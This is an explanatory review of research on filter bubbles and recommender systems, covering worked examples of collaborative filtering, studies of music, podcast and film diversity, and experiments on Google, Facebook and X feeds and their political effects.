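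Prior did not assign cable to people at random, and he relied on their own reports of whether they had voted. But the second interview makes it less likely that his results arose simply because well-informed people bought cable sooner. Earlier surveys, from 1996 to 2000, confirmed cable's effect on knowledge but not the internet's. The results may also depend on American television, since public broadcasters in many European countries kept showing news in the evening. Haugsgjerd, Hesstvedt and Karlsen (2021), in *Increased Media Choice and Political Knowledge Gaps*, call the general claim disputed.

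Sunstein worried about conservatives and liberals who never heard each other, but Prior found a different divide, between people who followed politics and people who had stopped following it. *So much news, so few fans* (2007) argued that the danger was that entertainment fans would not know who partisan commentators were, rather than that they would fall for them. If the people who stop voting are the less partisan ones, as Prior argued in a book that year, elections can become more polarised without anybody changing their mind.

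His work also suggests that the old critics overestimated the networks' hold on the public. Many people who watched the dinnertime newscasts had never been very interested in them.

### Pariser's filter bubble

On 4 December 2009 Google announced that it would personalise search results for everyone, including people who had not signed in. Pariser, in *The Filter Bubble* (2011), treated this as the start of a new era. Google would now use 57 signals, such as location, browser and earlier searches, to guess which pages each person would click on.

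He illustrated the change by asking two friends, both educated, left-leaning women in the north-east of the United States, to search for "BP". It was the spring of 2010, and oil was pouring into the Gulf of Mexico from a BP well. One got news of the spill, and the other got investment information and nothing about the spill except an advertisement from BP. In a talk, *Beware online "filter bubbles"*, he described two other friends who searched for "Egypt" during the protests of 2011. One got a page full of results about the protests, and the other got none.

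The examples are vivid but prove little. Search results also vary with time and location, and a company that is always testing its software may show two people different pages for reasons unrelated to who they are. The two women had similar politics, so the difference between their results cannot show that Google was separating left from right. A proper test would have many people search at the same moment and compare their results with unpersonalised ones. According to *Filter bubbles* (Miotto, Wan and Votta, 2025), research since then gives a more complicated picture.

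Pariser's other example was his own Facebook page. He had made a point of befriending conservatives, and one day he noticed that their links had vanished from his feed. Facebook's software had removed them because his clicks showed that he already preferred his progressive friends' links. In a radio interview, WNYC Studios' *The Filter Bubble*, he admitted that he also clicked on cat videos.

In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), Eli Pariser listed three features that he considered new: people are alone in their bubbles, they cannot see the filter at work, and they never chose to enter. Only the first was new, in that two neighbours could no longer assume they had seen the same page. Newspaper readers in the 1870s had not chosen their wire service either, and few knew of it.

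Companies personalised pages because more relevant pages let them sell more advertisements, a motive Negroponte had described in 1993. Unlike Negroponte, Pariser thought personalisation was bad for people as citizens even when it pleased them as consumers. In *How the net traps us all in our own little bubbles* (2011), he observed that people readily press "Like" on a friend's marathon but not on a report of killings in Darfur.

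That complaint fits poorly with his claim that each bubble is unique. He thought people respond to a narrow set of subjects, such as sex, gossip, violence and celebrity. If so, software that follows their clicks might show everyone much the same narrow range of material.

Like early critics of the news agencies, he also objected that a few companies decided what the public saw. In his talk he compared the web to the newspapers of 1915, before journalists had developed a code of ethics. He asked the people who ran Google and Facebook to build a similar sense of civic duty into their software, and suggested on the radio that Facebook put an "Important" button beside "Like".

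## How recommendation systems work and what they did to music and film

Pariser saw only the effects of personalisation, when links disappeared from his Facebook page. Music and film services are useful for studying the effects of the recommender systems behind such pages, because they log every play and a few have let researchers compare people who received different recommendations. Most of the studies date from before 2025. They concern taste rather than politics, so they can show whether people's listening and viewing became narrower or more alike, but not whether people agree more.

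### From a catalogue to a row of suggestions

A film service may hold thousands of titles, while a screen has room for perhaps ten. The software usually gets from one to the other in a cycle of five steps:

1. **Gathering candidates.** Quick rules pick out a few hundred titles, such as new releases, current hits and films that similar customers have watched.
2. **Predicting the response.** A slower model gives each candidate a score, for example the chance that this customer will press play.
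3. **Ranking.** The software sorts the candidates by score and often adjusts the order, so that a row does not consist entirely of crime dramas.
4. **Recording.** The service logs what the customer played, skipped or abandoned.
5. **Retraining.** Engineers refit the model to the new records, and the cycle starts again.

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) compares scoring methods using a formula that many of them share. Each user and each item has a list of numbers. The software multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If a viewer's list is 0.9 for comedy and 0.1 for horror, and a film's list is 0.2 for comedy and 0.8 for horror, the score is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.26.

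Recommendation methods differ in how they get the lists of numbers that represent users and items. A popularity chart gives every user the same list, so everybody sees the same ranking. Content-based systems use descriptions of the items, such as a film's genre or the sound of a recording. Collaborative filtering uses only the record of who chose what. One popular form, matrix factorisation, finds the lists that best reproduce the table of past choices, with perhaps twenty numbers for each user and each film, and nobody has to label the numbers with genres such as comedy.

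### Four viewers and four films

An older form of collaborative filtering compares users directly, and a small example can be worked by hand. In the example, a 1 means the person has watched the film.

| Viewer | Thriller | Family comedy | Superhero film | Documentary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cara | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dan | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The similarity of two viewers is the number of films both have watched, divided by the square root of the product of their individual totals. Ann has watched two films and Ben four, with two in common, so their similarity is 2/√(2 × 4), or 0.71. Ann's similarity is 0.50 with Cara and 0 with Dan.

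To score a film that Ann has not seen, the software adds up her similarities with the people who have seen it. The superhero film scores 0.71 + 0.50 + 0 = 1.21, and the documentary scores 0.71 from Ben alone, so the software recommends the superhero film to Ann. By the same method, it recommends the family comedy to Cara and the thriller to Dan. It has nothing to recommend to Ben, who has seen every film.

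If all three accept, each has watched something new, but they have also become more alike. Ann and Dan, who had no films in common, now share two and have a similarity of 0.82. The documentary still has one viewer, and its share of all viewings has fallen from one in nine to one in twelve. Nobody disliked it, but it lost every comparison because only one person had watched it. This tendency to favour whatever already has an audience is called popularity bias.

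The same formula can also separate people by taste. Suppose ten customers watch only horror and ten watch only romance. The similarity between any horror fan and any romance fan is zero, so each group gets suggestions based only on what its own members watch. A chart of the most popular films would have shown all twenty the same titles. People with mixed tastes, like Ben, are similar to members of both groups, which lets the formula suggest one group's films to the other.

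*Mitigating Filter Bubble from the Perspective of Community Detection* (Tang, Huang and Sang, 2025) examined records from Gowalla, an app on which people checked in at places they visited, and found that recommendations tended to separate users. The researchers used software to sort users and places into communities with many links inside them. About 78 per cent of users' past choices fell within their own community, compared with 90 per cent of the places in their top-twenty recommendations. People whose past choices had ranged widely got recommendations that ranged slightly more widely still, while most of those who had kept largely to their own community got recommendations that kept to it even more. These figures describe only what was recommended, and people may have ignored much of it.

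### How a small lead grows

Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, analysed what happens when a recommender bases its suggestions on past sales. Their simplest model has two products, white and black, with equal sales at the start. Without advice, each shopper buys white with probability *p*. The recommender always suggests whichever product has sold more so far, and the shopper follows the suggestion with probability *r*.

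If white is ahead, the share *r* of shoppers who follow the advice all buy white, as does a share *p* of the rest, so white gets *p*(1 − *r*) + *r* of new sales. If black is ahead, white gets only *p*(1 − *r*). With *p* = 0.7 and *r* = 0.5, these come to 0.85 and 0.35. Either lead sustains itself, because a product with 85 per cent of new sales stays ahead and one with 35 per cent stays behind. White ends with 85 per cent in about 73 runs out of 100. In the other 27, black happens to sell well early on and finishes with 65 per cent, although most shoppers would have chosen white without the recommender. White's average share over many runs is still a little over 70 per cent, so the recommender hardly changes the average but can change any one market a great deal.

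A simulation of 50 shoppers and 50 products tested how working versions of real recommenders affected inequality in sales. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all products sell equally and approaches 1 when a few take nearly all sales, averaged 0.72 without recommendations and 0.81 with simple collaborative filtering. Some companies try to correct for popularity bias by giving less weight to products that already sell well, and collaborative filtering with this correction gave 0.74.

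The shoppers still learned about more products. The average shopper had heard of 6.0 at the start, and of 6.3 after simple filtering or 6.8 after the corrected version. A recommender can therefore introduce people to new things and still narrow the market as a whole, because it introduces everybody to the same things.

Software can also mark down popular titles, for example by dividing each film's score by the number of people who have watched it. Ann's best match then becomes the documentary, with 0.71 against 0.40 for the superhero film, and Cara and Dan get the documentary as well. In this small example, the change spreads viewing more evenly across the four films, but the viewers are still more alike than before.

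The simulation's results depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that a recommendation makes a product stand out. When recommendations only told shoppers that a product existed, the Gini coefficient rose by 1.4 per cent with simple filtering and fell by 1.4 per cent with the corrected version. The second is that shoppers would otherwise have had no common guide. A list of the five best-sellers produced a coefficient of 0.85, higher than with either recommender, so a shop that replaced such a list with collaborative filtering would have spread its sales more widely.

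### Listeners with more in common

In *Will the Global Village Fracture Into Tribes?*, Hosanagar, Fleder and two colleagues (2014) then studied whether recommendations left real listeners with more or less in common. They used data from a free add-on to Apple's iTunes that suggested songs by artists similar to the one playing. When someone installed it, the add-on sent its maker the person's library with the date of every song, so the researchers could see what people had collected before they received any suggestions.

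They compared 858 people who installed the add-on in March 2007 with 858 people with similar habits who installed it later that year. In the first group, the share of pairs who had added songs by at least one artist in common rose from 24 per cent in January and February to 46 per cent in March and April. In the comparison group, it stayed at 20 per cent.

More than half of this increase came from people adding more songs. Those with the add-on added 173,088 songs in the second period, up from 97,226, and people who collect more music are more likely to share an artist by chance. When the researchers drew random samples to hold the number of songs constant, the share of linked pairs still rose to 35 per cent. Even as the listeners came to have more in common, the number of different artists they collected as a group rose from 9,709 to 13,741. Their songs were also spread more evenly across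 artists, with the Gini coefficient falling from 0.906 to 0.877.

This may look like the opposite of the simulated result for concentration because the two recommenders were different. The iTunes add-on relied 90 per cent on descriptions of the music and only 10 per cent on what other listeners did, so it was largely outside the loop in which sales and recommendations increase each other.

The researchers did not assign the add-on at random. Someone who installs a tool for finding music may be about to collect more music anyway, and matching people on their past habits cannot rule that out. The study also left out people who removed the add-on, and it may have helped them least. The study describes listeners in 2007, who collected songs instead of streaming them.

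### Narrowing with and without recommendations

Film ratings gave a longer record. In *Exploring the filter bubble*, Nguyen, Hui and colleagues (2014) studied MovieLens, a research website where people rate films and get recommendations by collaborative filtering. They used the tags that users had given each film to calculate how varied a set of films was. In a post titled *Taking Recommendations Improves Consumption Diversity*, the lead researcher set out the questions of whether the range of recommended films narrowed as people went on rating, and whether the range of films they watched did too.

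The range of films the site recommended did narrow slightly over time. But people who watched the recommended films narrowed their viewing less than others did, and they gave their films better ratings. This study was also observational, so the people who followed recommendations may simply have been more adventurous to begin with.

Later citations have reported this finding incompletely. Xie and Qi (2026), in *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, cite it as showing that collaborative filtering reduces the diversity of content over time. That is true of the recommended lists, but it omits the results for people who followed the recommendations.

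If people's choices narrow without recommendations, comparing their later choices with their earlier ones will wrongly attribute some of that narrowing to the software. Someone who enjoyed one heist film has good reason to expect to enjoy another, and less reason to try an opera. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, a later simulation, reproduces the MovieLens pattern with viewers who choose increasingly similar items even without recommendations. In the simulation, recommendations widened each viewer's range and made viewers more alike.

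*Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) measured how musically varied each person's listening was. It found that listening through recommendations was associated with less variety than listening people chose for themselves. People whose listening became more varied over time did so by relying less on recommendations.

This doesn't show that the recommendations caused the narrowing. The same person may let the software choose when they want background music for an evening, and search for music when they feel curious. The paper's randomised experiment found that recommendations were more effective for listeners with narrow tastes, but it did not test whether recommendations had narrowed those tastes.

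### The podcast experiment

A larger experiment on Spotify did assign people at random to different kinds of recommendations. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* reports on 852,937 paying subscribers in seventeen countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in April and May 2019, all of them saw a row called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app. Half saw the ten podcasts most popular with people of their own age group, gender and country. The others saw ten that a model had picked for each of them, based mainly on the music they had played.

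Personal suggestions raised the number of podcasts played by 29 per cent. Almost all of the gain came from people who would otherwise have played none. The researchers then measured variety across thirteen categories, such as comedy and true crime, and the results for individuals and for the group differed:

- **Within each person**, variety was 11.5 per cent lower among those who played at least one podcast.
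- **Between people**, difference was 6 per cent higher.
- **Across podcasts**, plays were more evenly spread, with a Gini coefficient of 0.64 instead of 0.69.

Critics of personalised feeds expected this pattern, and it comes from the study with the strongest design of any here. The figure for variety within each person is the least reliable of the three, because personal suggestions brought in many new listeners, so the people who played a podcast differed somewhat between the two groups. The researchers also estimated the effect on people who would have listened in either case, and still found a fall in variety.

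The way the researchers counted categories is a harder problem. When a podcast had several labels, they split each play between the labels. One play of a podcast labelled comedy, educational, family and stories therefore counted as highly varied, while playing three different news podcasts counted as no variety. The average listener played only one or two podcasts in the fortnight, so much of the measured variety must have come from the labels. The researchers acknowledge that they could not tell how much of the drop came from podcasts with fewer labels.

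Most of the difference appeared in plays from the app's home page, where the row was. In plays from other parts of the app, such as search, variety within each person was 3 per cent lower, and the difference between people hardly changed. The effects shrank quickly after the experiment, and the researchers infer that a firm can "course correct" if it dislikes the result. This is mildly reassuring about a fortnight's exposure, but it is little evidence about the effects of years of personal suggestions. Spotify also removed the row for a time and then gave the personalised version to everybody, which ended the comparison.

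Later papers have misreported both Spotify studies. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* (Koley and Digrajkar, 2025) cites Anderson and colleagues for a drop in diversity after Twitter reordered its timeline in 2016, and describes the podcast experiment as one that removed recommendations from Reddit, but neither study examined those sites.

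### Compared with what?

The studies disagree less once the alternative to recommendation is set beside each result.

| Study | Recommendations compared with | Variety within each person | Difference between people | Concentration on a few items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleder and Hosanagar, simple filtering (simulation) | No recommendations | Fell in purchases | Fell | Rose |
| Hosanagar and colleagues (iTunes) | No add-on | Rose | Fell | Fell |
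| *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (simulation) | No recommendations | Rose | Fell | Not given here |
| *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (podcasts) | Popular podcasts for the same age, gender and country | Fell among listeners | Rose | Fell |

Recommendations made people's choices more alike when they would otherwise have had no suggestions, but personal recommendations made them less alike when they would otherwise have seen a common list of hits. This is probably because people who find music on their own, through their friends and record collections, start with very different choices, which a shared source of suggestions makes more similar, while people who all see the same chart start with similar choices, which personal lists make more varied.

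Four studies are too few to establish this as a rule, particularly as two are simulations. A 2019 experiment by Lee and Hosanagar, on purchases rather than plays, found that recommendations left individual variety the same or raised it, and concentrated sales overall. But the pattern explains why people could fear fragmentation and sameness at once, since a streaming service looks fragmented compared with the radio chart and uniform compared with browsing in a thousand different record shops.

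### Whether recommendation makes culture more alike

Critics of recommender systems raised the old worry about uniformity before Pariser published his book. *Online Monoculture and the End of the Niche*, a 2009 blog post, responds to people who say that Netflix has shown them films they had never heard of. It uses Fleder and Hosanagar's simulations to argue that their experience is a poor guide to the whole market, because each viewer can discover new films while viewers as a group watch a narrower range.

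Chaney and colleagues tested this worry by simulating repeated retraining. They created 100 users with fixed tastes and added ten new items at every step. Each user chose one item per step based on its appeal and its place in the list. An item in tenth place had to appeal about six times as much as the top item for the user to pick it. They ran the simulation with each of six recommenders, including one that ranked items at random and an ideal one that used each user's true tastes.

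The researchers paired each user with the most similar other user and calculated what share of the items either had chosen were chosen by both. They then compared this overlap with what an ideal recommender would produce. Training the software only once made users slightly too alike at first, but the excess then shrank. Retraining it at every step, on choices it had influenced, made users more alike than their tastes warranted, and the gap kept growing. This happened with every method except random ranking. The extra similarity did not make users more satisfied, and it tended to be greatest among those the recommender served worst.

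The loop works because the record of choices doesn't separate users' tastes from the position of items on the screen. A user who picked a film because it was listed first produces the same data as one who searched for it. The next version of the model treats both choices as evidence of taste and recommends the film more widely, which produces more of the same data. The overlap also appeared among users whom the researchers paired at random, so whole populations converged as well as groups of similar people. Chaney and colleagues suggest that mass conformity and small echo chambers may both result from software that relies too heavily on what it has already learned about people.

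A simulation can show that such a loop is possible, but not how strong it is on a real service. The simulated users got some new items outside the recommendations, as real users do, but their tastes never changed. Real users change their minds and grow tired of what they are shown. Some of the harm also looks avoidable. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues weighted past choices differently to account for what the recommender had shown people, which increased satisfaction and reduced similarity.

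Companies have some reason to make such corrections. Bengani, Stray and Thorburn (2023), in *What is media diversity and do recommender systems have it?*, point out that working services typically include steps to vary what they show, which simple textbook systems lack. Anderson and colleagues report that Spotify users with varied listening were less likely to leave and more likely to become paying subscribers. If variety keeps people subscribed, a service that narrows what they listen to is losing money. It may narrow their listening anyway, since it sees extra plays within days but takes months to notice lost subscribers.

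Users may not notice these corrections. Xie and Qi, who work for the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, interviewed twelve young adults who used content feeds daily, and all twelve said their feeds became repetitive. The group was small, and the researchers had recruited it for a study of that problem. Nine said they wanted something different but could not say what. In a laboratory test with 28 people, participants explored an average of 7.4 categories with an assistant that described their current feed and offered a few directions to click, compared with 4.1 with a chatbot that waited for them to type. This suggests that some narrowness comes from the design of the screen, since people cannot search for interests they have not yet discovered.

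People do not always want variety. *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (2023) contrasts someone looking up the score of a local football match, who needs a narrow list, with someone looking for a child's present with nothing particular in mind, who needs a broad one.

Hosanagar and colleagues offer a different reply, that some convergence is welcome. People enjoy a film partly because they can talk about it with others who have seen it, and Sunstein made much the same case for shared newscasts. If overlap grows because people discover more music, as it seems to have done among the iTunes listeners, the listeners don't seem to lose, but the musicians whom the software never recommends do. The documentary with a single viewer is a similar case in film.

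### Radio, streaming and the spread of viewing

Radio is the common alternative to a music service. *Follow the guides* (2021), a study of music streaming, compares users' listening histories with the programmes of popular French radio stations in the same period. The stations repeated songs more than most users did, but they often played more songs by less popular artists. The study also separates software recommendations from playlists made by human editors. The two could push a person's listening in opposite directions, and the direction depended on the kind of listener. The study concludes that "filter niches" describes the result better than "filter bubbles".

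More recent research has kept to this kind of comparison. *Reframing the filter bubble through diverse scale effects in online music consumption* (Shakespeare, Chareyron and Roth, 2025) describes a shift towards comparison in research on how platforms affect the variety of what people listen to. This is sensible because a measure of one listener's variety means little without another way of listening to compare it with.

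Viewing and listening are now widely spread, according to industry figures, though these don't measure how much recommenders contributed. Netflix reported that its members watched more than 95 billion hours in the first half of 2025. The most popular title, the British drama *Adolescence*, accounted for about 555 million of them, or 0.6 per cent. Music listening is spread widely but very unevenly. The data company Luminate counted about 184 million tracks on streaming services in 2023, of which about 159 million had no more than 1,000 plays that year.

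Netflix viewers can differ far more in which titles they watch than viewers of three networks could. But their viewing comes from fewer sources, because one company has licensed or commissioned everything the service suggests.

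## Tests of social media, search and news feeds, 2010–2026

Researchers first tested the filter bubble idea on news by recording which websites people visited. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, two of the economists who studied the partisan newspapers of 1924, published the best-known early test in 2011. Their American browsing data came from 2009, just before Google began to personalise search for everyone.

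### Audiences online and offline

Gentzkow and Shapiro used an isolation index. They calculated the conservative share of each outlet's audience, averaged those shares over the outlets that conservatives visited, and subtracted the same average for liberals. For example, if 80 of 100 conservatives and 20 of 100 liberals visit one site, and the rest visit another, the average conservative visits a site whose audience is 68 per cent conservative (0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20). For the average liberal the figure is 32 per cent, so the index is 36 points. It would be 0 if both sides used the same sites equally and 100 if no site had a mixed audience.

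The index for online news was 7.5 points, higher than for broadcast television news (1.8) or cable news (3.3), but lower than for national newspapers (10.4) and far lower than for the people with whom Americans discussed politics (39.4).

The index was low partly because most online news reading took place on a few large sites, such as Yahoo News and CNN, that people of both parties used. Visitors to the websites of the conservative broadcasters Rush Limbaugh and Glenn Beck were more likely than the typical online news reader to have visited the *New York Times* site, because people who seek out partisan news tend to read a lot of news of every kind. The index counted visits to whole sites, so it could not show whether two Yahoo News readers had opened any of the same articles.

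In a 2016 article, Seth Flaxman, Sharad Goel and Justin Rao compared how 50,000 Americans had reached news stories in 2013. Liberals and conservatives differed more in the stories they reached through social networks or search engines than in those they found by going directly to a news site. But social networks and search engines also brought people more material from the side they liked less. Both results are possible because, when people reach more outlets altogether, each person's reading can become more varied while the differences between people also grow.

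Neither effect made much difference overall. Most people went straight to the home page of a favourite outlet, usually a mainstream one, and only about one in 300 clicks out of Facebook went to substantive news. The records cover only what people opened, so researchers cannot tell from them whether software hid the other side's stories or people scrolled past them.

### News that people meet by accident

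In 2018 Richard Fletcher and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, who study news at Oxford, used surveys from Italy, Australia, Britain and the United States to compare people who saw news on social media while using it for other reasons with people who did not use social media at all. The first group used more online news sources, and the difference was larger for young people and those with little interest in news. Prior had found that cable and the internet let uninterested viewers avoid the news, but social media seems to have exposed them to a little of it again.

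Surveys depend on what people remember, so other researchers recorded browsing instead. Democratic Audit's *News website, search engine or social media?* (2019) describes a study that tracked 302 Dutch internet users through a browser plugin, and notes that few people go to social media for news. *More diverse, more politically varied*, a later study by Fletcher and colleagues, used British tracking data. It covered about 3,000 people's visits to 21 popular news sites from desktop or laptop computers over one month, according to The Next Web's *Study* (2021). People who used search engines, social media and news aggregators visited a wider range of outlets, but partisan outlets were also more prominent in their reading. *Annex 2 online intermediaries diversity of news content*, by the British communications regulator Ofcom, also links these services to a wider range of outlets, among about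 8,500 people in autumn 2021.

None of this shows that search or social media caused the wider reading, since people who follow the news keenly may use every route more. Kiddle, Kroon and colleagues (2026), in *Do news access pathways moderate filter bubbles?*, dealt with part of this problem by comparing each person's reading at different times. They collected about a year of browsing history from 179 volunteers in the Netherlands. If someone's reading is more varied when they rely on search, lifelong curiosity about the news cannot be the reason, because it was there at other times too.

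On this comparison, search and social media widened the range of outlets and topics that people read, compared with going directly to news sites. Part of the gain in outlets faded with sustained use, while the range of topics changed over time in much the same way whichever route people took. This fading is the closest match in these browsing records to the gradual narrowing that Pariser predicted, but it reversed only part of the gain those services had produced.

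Kiddle and colleagues also warn that averages over a whole sample can hide opposing patterns of selection. For example, if people with narrow news diets used search the most, search would appear to narrow people's reading in a simple comparison of users, even if it widened what each of them read. Their own method cannot rule out temporary causes, such as a political crisis that might send a person both to Google and to six different newspapers in the same week.

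### Results shown and results chosen on Google

Search engines also seem to give news sites more politically mixed audiences. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) placed people on a political scale from 0 to 10 and measured how widely each news site's visitors were spread along it. The average variance was 2.92 for visits that did not involve Google and 3.59 for visits through Google Search. These figures do not show what Google offered each person.

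Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, recorded both the Google results people saw and the ones they followed. During the American elections of 2018 and 2020, volunteers installed a browser extension that saved each results page they viewed. The researchers also collected data on the volunteers' overall browsing. The 2020 data included 227,659 results pages from 459 people. *Nature* published a version of the study in 2023.

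They scored each news site from −1, if only Democrats shared it on Twitter, to 1, if only Republicans did. They then calculated the gap in average score between strong Republicans and strong Democrats.

| News that the researchers scored | Gap in 2018 | Gap in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Shown in Google results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Followed from Google results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Visited anywhere on the web | 0.206 | 0.134 |

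The 2020 gap in what Google showed was small, about the distance between the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* on the same scale. Differences in age and search terms largely accounted for it. Robertson and colleagues conclude that people's own choices, rather than Google's software, led them to partisan news.

That is a strong result for search, but the last row of the table is a poor measure of free choice. A person's browsing includes pages they reached through Facebook, an email newsletter or a friend's message, and software may have selected some of those links. The scores also describe whole sites, so they would not differ if Google showed two people different articles from the same newspaper. The search terms were also related to people's politics. Someone who has picked up a phrase from a partisan broadcaster may type it into Google and get results that use the same phrase.

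The small gap looks less reassuring to anyone who fears uniform news. Robertson and colleagues note earlier audits in which Google returned much the same news sites for the same search, mostly mainstream national ones. People using Google can therefore avoid filter bubbles partly because it sends them to the same newsrooms.

### Software and friends on Facebook

In 2015 Eytan Bakshy, Solomon Messing and Lada Adamic of Facebook tried to measure how much the company's software and its users each contributed to one-sided news. They studied 10.1 million American users who had stated their politics on their profiles, and tracked how much serious news from the other side remained at each step.

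If people had received news stories at random from everyone on Facebook, about 45 per cent of what liberals got and 40 per cent of what conservatives got would have come from the other side. Among the stories their friends shared, the figures were 24 per cent for liberals and 35 per cent for conservatives. Facebook's software then made stories from the other side 8 per cent less likely to appear on screen for liberals and 5 per cent less likely for conservatives. Liberals were 6 per cent less likely to click on those that did appear, and conservatives were 17 per cent less likely.

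The paper concluded that people's own choices limited their exposure to opposing news more than the software did. Its figures support this for conservatives, but for liberals the software removed slightly more opposing news than their choices about what to click did. The largest narrowing, especially for liberals, came from who their friends were.

Critics pointed out that people who state their politics on Facebook are unusual, and Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, describe them as a small minority of active users. It is also harder to separate the effects of software and choice than the percentages make it seem, because rankings and clicks influence each other, as in the simulations by Chaney and colleagues.

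In a 2018 experiment on Facebook, the economist Roee Levy offered randomly chosen people subscriptions to either liberal or conservative news outlets. Facebook's software showed subscribers fewer posts from an outlet when they disagreed with its politics than when they agreed, though it may have done so because they ignored the opposing posts. People who received opposing news became less hostile to the other party, but Levy found no effect on their political opinions.

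### The 2020 election experiments

For the 2020 American election, researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on a much larger set of studies. Meta could not block publication of the results. But *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) quotes the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, as saying that the company had "set the agenda" in ways that reduced the academics' independence. Wagner still judged the studies rigorous.

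Nyhan and colleagues found that the median American Facebook user got 50.4 per cent of the posts in their feed from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7 per cent from sources on the other side. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their posts from like-minded sources. Political posts and news each made up only about 7 per cent of the median user's feed.

Audiences for political news were much more divided. According to Iyer's summary, another of the studies covered 208 million Facebook users and found an index of segregation of about 35 points for the websites behind political news links. That is close to the invented example of two sites with audiences split 80 to 20, and nearly five times the figure for online news in 2009. The comparison with 2009 is rough, because the Facebook figure covers only political news, and Facebook estimated its users'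 politics with software that may have relied on some of the same habits that the index measures.

Three experiments then randomly assigned people to altered feeds from late September to late December 2020. One showed posts in chronological order, one removed all reshared posts, and one moved posts from like-minded sources down the feed. The table shows the average makeup of each group's Facebook feed, in percentages.

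| Feed | Like-minded sources | Opposing sources | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's usual feed | 53.7 | 20.7 | 25.6 |
| Newest posts first | 48.1 | 18.7 | 33.2 |
| No reshared posts | 51.1 | 19.7 | 29.2 |
| Like-minded posts moved down | 36.2 | 27.9 | 35.9 |

As Pariser had said, Facebook's usual ranking gave people more from like-minded sources than a chronological feed would have done (12 per cent more). But it also gave them 11 per cent more from opposing sources, and it reduced the share of posts from moderate or politically mixed sources. The ranking therefore made the sources in people's feeds more political, but barely changed the balance between like-minded and opposing ones.

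Other changes were larger. According to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), the 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users in the chronological feed experiment spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content, and those on Facebook saw less uncivil content. People whose feeds excluded reshared posts saw much less political news and knew less about current events, because more reshared news came from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones.

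The researchers detected no change in dislike of the other party or disagreement over policy in any of the three experiments. Nyhan and colleagues, who moved like-minded posts down the feeds of their 23,377 participants, could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each of eight measures.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that a few months in a slanted feed makes people much more extreme. They are less informative about small effects, or about the effects of earlier years of use. Participants' friends kept their usual feeds, so the experiments could not test what would happen if a whole country's feeds changed at once. The experiments also took place during a heated campaign, when few people were likely to change their minds.

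The group that kept the usual feed was also an imperfect comparison, because that feed was changing. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to its news feed around the election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. The chronological experiment had found 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content in the usual feed than in the chronological one. In separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 per cent in an overlapping period. Much of the apparent benefit of the usual feed may therefore have come from temporary measures. The size of their effect is unknown because Meta has not published the exact timing of most of the changes and the two studies measured untrustworthy content differently.

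### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Everyone in the chronological experiment had been using an algorithmic feed before it began. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) could study switches between feeds in both directions because X, formerly Twitter, let its users choose. The "For you" tab showed posts software had picked, including some from strangers, and the "Following" tab showed posts from accounts the user followed, newest first. The researchers worked without the company's help.

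In July 2023 the polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. About 76 per cent already used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and the rest used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of these feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 6,043 people who finished the first survey, 4,965 also finished the last.

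Among the roughly 1,200 people who had started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm used X more and moved to the right on several questions:

- They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues that Republicans considered important, such as inflation, immigration and crime.
- They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable.
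- They were 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky, the president of Ukraine.

On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. Most of it came from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed. The algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people identified with or on affective polarisation.

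Among the 3,759 people who had started on the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no comparable effect. The estimate for the same index was 0.017, in the conservative direction if anything. This group was three times as large as the group that had started without the algorithm, so a shift of 0.12 back towards the left would have been detected.

To see what the algorithm did, the researchers asked some participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Software then sorted the accounts behind the posts into types.

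| Type of account | Chronological feed (posts in 100) | Algorithmic feed (posts in 100) |
|---|---|---|
| News organisations | 26.7 | 11.3 |
| Political activists | 21.5 | 27.3 |
| Entertainment | 42.4 | 51.6 |
| Official accounts | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| Others | 4.5 | 4.7 |

Posts by news organisations fell by more than half, with liberal and conservative outlets losing about equally. The share of conservative posts rose from 14.6% to 17.1%, and that of liberal posts from 32.0% to 33.0%. The researchers counted the accounts that posted, not the original producers of the information. The fall in news organisations' posts therefore does not mean that less of the feed drew on professional reporting, since an activist may be commenting on a newspaper's story.

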